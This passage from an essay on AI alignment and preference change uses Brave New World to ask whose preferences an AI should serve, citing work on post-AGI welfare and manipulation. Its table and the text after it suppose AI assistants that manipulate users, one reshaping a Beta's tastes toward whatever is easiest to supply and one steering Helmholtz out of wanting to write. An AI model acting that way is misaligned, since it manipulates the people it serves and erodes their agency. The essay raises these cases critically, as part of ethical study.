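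A different response is to stop measuring success by satisfied preferences. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, considers an economy in which AI systems can do a large share of valuable mental work. If those systems also help to create people's wants, what people buy or keep using is no longer independent evidence that they are better off. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) makes a related point about the basic economic theorem that competitive markets, under certain conditions, leave no way to benefit one person without making another worse off. The theorem assumes that the people who choose are also the people whose preferences define welfare. This can fail when AI systems act for people and shape what they prefer.

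Ruan proposes to judge systems by whether they give people a lasting ability to flourish, an objective standard of the kind Nussbaum defends. The theory sets minimum levels of health, material security and agency that gains elsewhere cannot offset. Agency includes freedom from manipulation and the ability to refuse or leave. The World State would do well on security and badly on agency, and its stunting of Epsilons would count against it however much everyone else enjoyed the results. But Ruan leaves the exact minimums to democratic, constitutional and professional decision, so the theory still depends on who takes part in those decisions.

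### Whose preferences should count

The table shows what two hypothetical AI systems would probably do under five answers to the question of whose preferences count. One system advises the government that is deciding whether to build the first hatchery. The other serves a Beta in Mond's London after the hatchery has been built.

| What counts | Adviser before the first hatchery | Assistant to a Beta |
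|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | Advises against it | Supplies games, lovers and soma |
| Later preferences | Recommends it, with thorough conditioning | Strengthens her taste for whatever is easiest to supply |
| Idealised preferences: what people would want with full information and time to reflect | Probably advises against it | Changes nothing if her conditioned standards survive reflection |
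| Preferences about how preferences may change | Advises against it, if citizens object to conditioning | Accepts conditioning, because she does |
| A standard agreed by the public | Advises against it, if the public has ruled out conditioning | Follows Mond's rules, because the public supports them |

The choice between the first two answers matters more to a dissenter. An assistant that served Helmholtz's present preferences would help him write, whereas one that served his later preferences could score better by getting him to stop wanting to.

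Using idealised preferences to correct for conditioning requires someone to decide which conditions are ideal. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that favouring the preferences we form through calm, informed reflection is itself a preference. Some people think their truest preferences appear when they are emotional. Even if an assistant gave a Beta every book in Mond's safe and a year to read them, she might still judge them by the standards she learned in her sleep.

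Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about which preferences to have from preferences about how to acquire them. A man may be happy to come to love opera by going to performances, but object to a drug that would produce the same love overnight. Many people seem to have such preferences about AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents rejected systems that influence their users' opinions, a category that included biased systems, and no other trait drew as much opposition. The figure includes only people who raised the matter, so the others did not necessarily approve.

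Anyone who wants to respect these preferences has to separate learning from manipulation in actual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, counts a change of values as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically hers. These are reasonable signs in someone whose habits of reflection formed independently of the system. They are less useful for a person who grew up with it, because it may have shaped what feels authentic to her. In *Brave New World*, a Beta's opinions feel entirely her own even though she was conditioned to hold them.

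A public standard can prohibit a method of influence in advance, regardless of how the people subjected to it later feel. Franklin and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibited AI systems from using subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause physical or psychological harm. An AI system that taught children in their sleep might well fall under the first part of that rule, but Mond would argue that it caused no harm and point to a generation of healthy, cheerful adults as proof. A court could rule against him only if its definition of harm did not depend on whether the victim minds.
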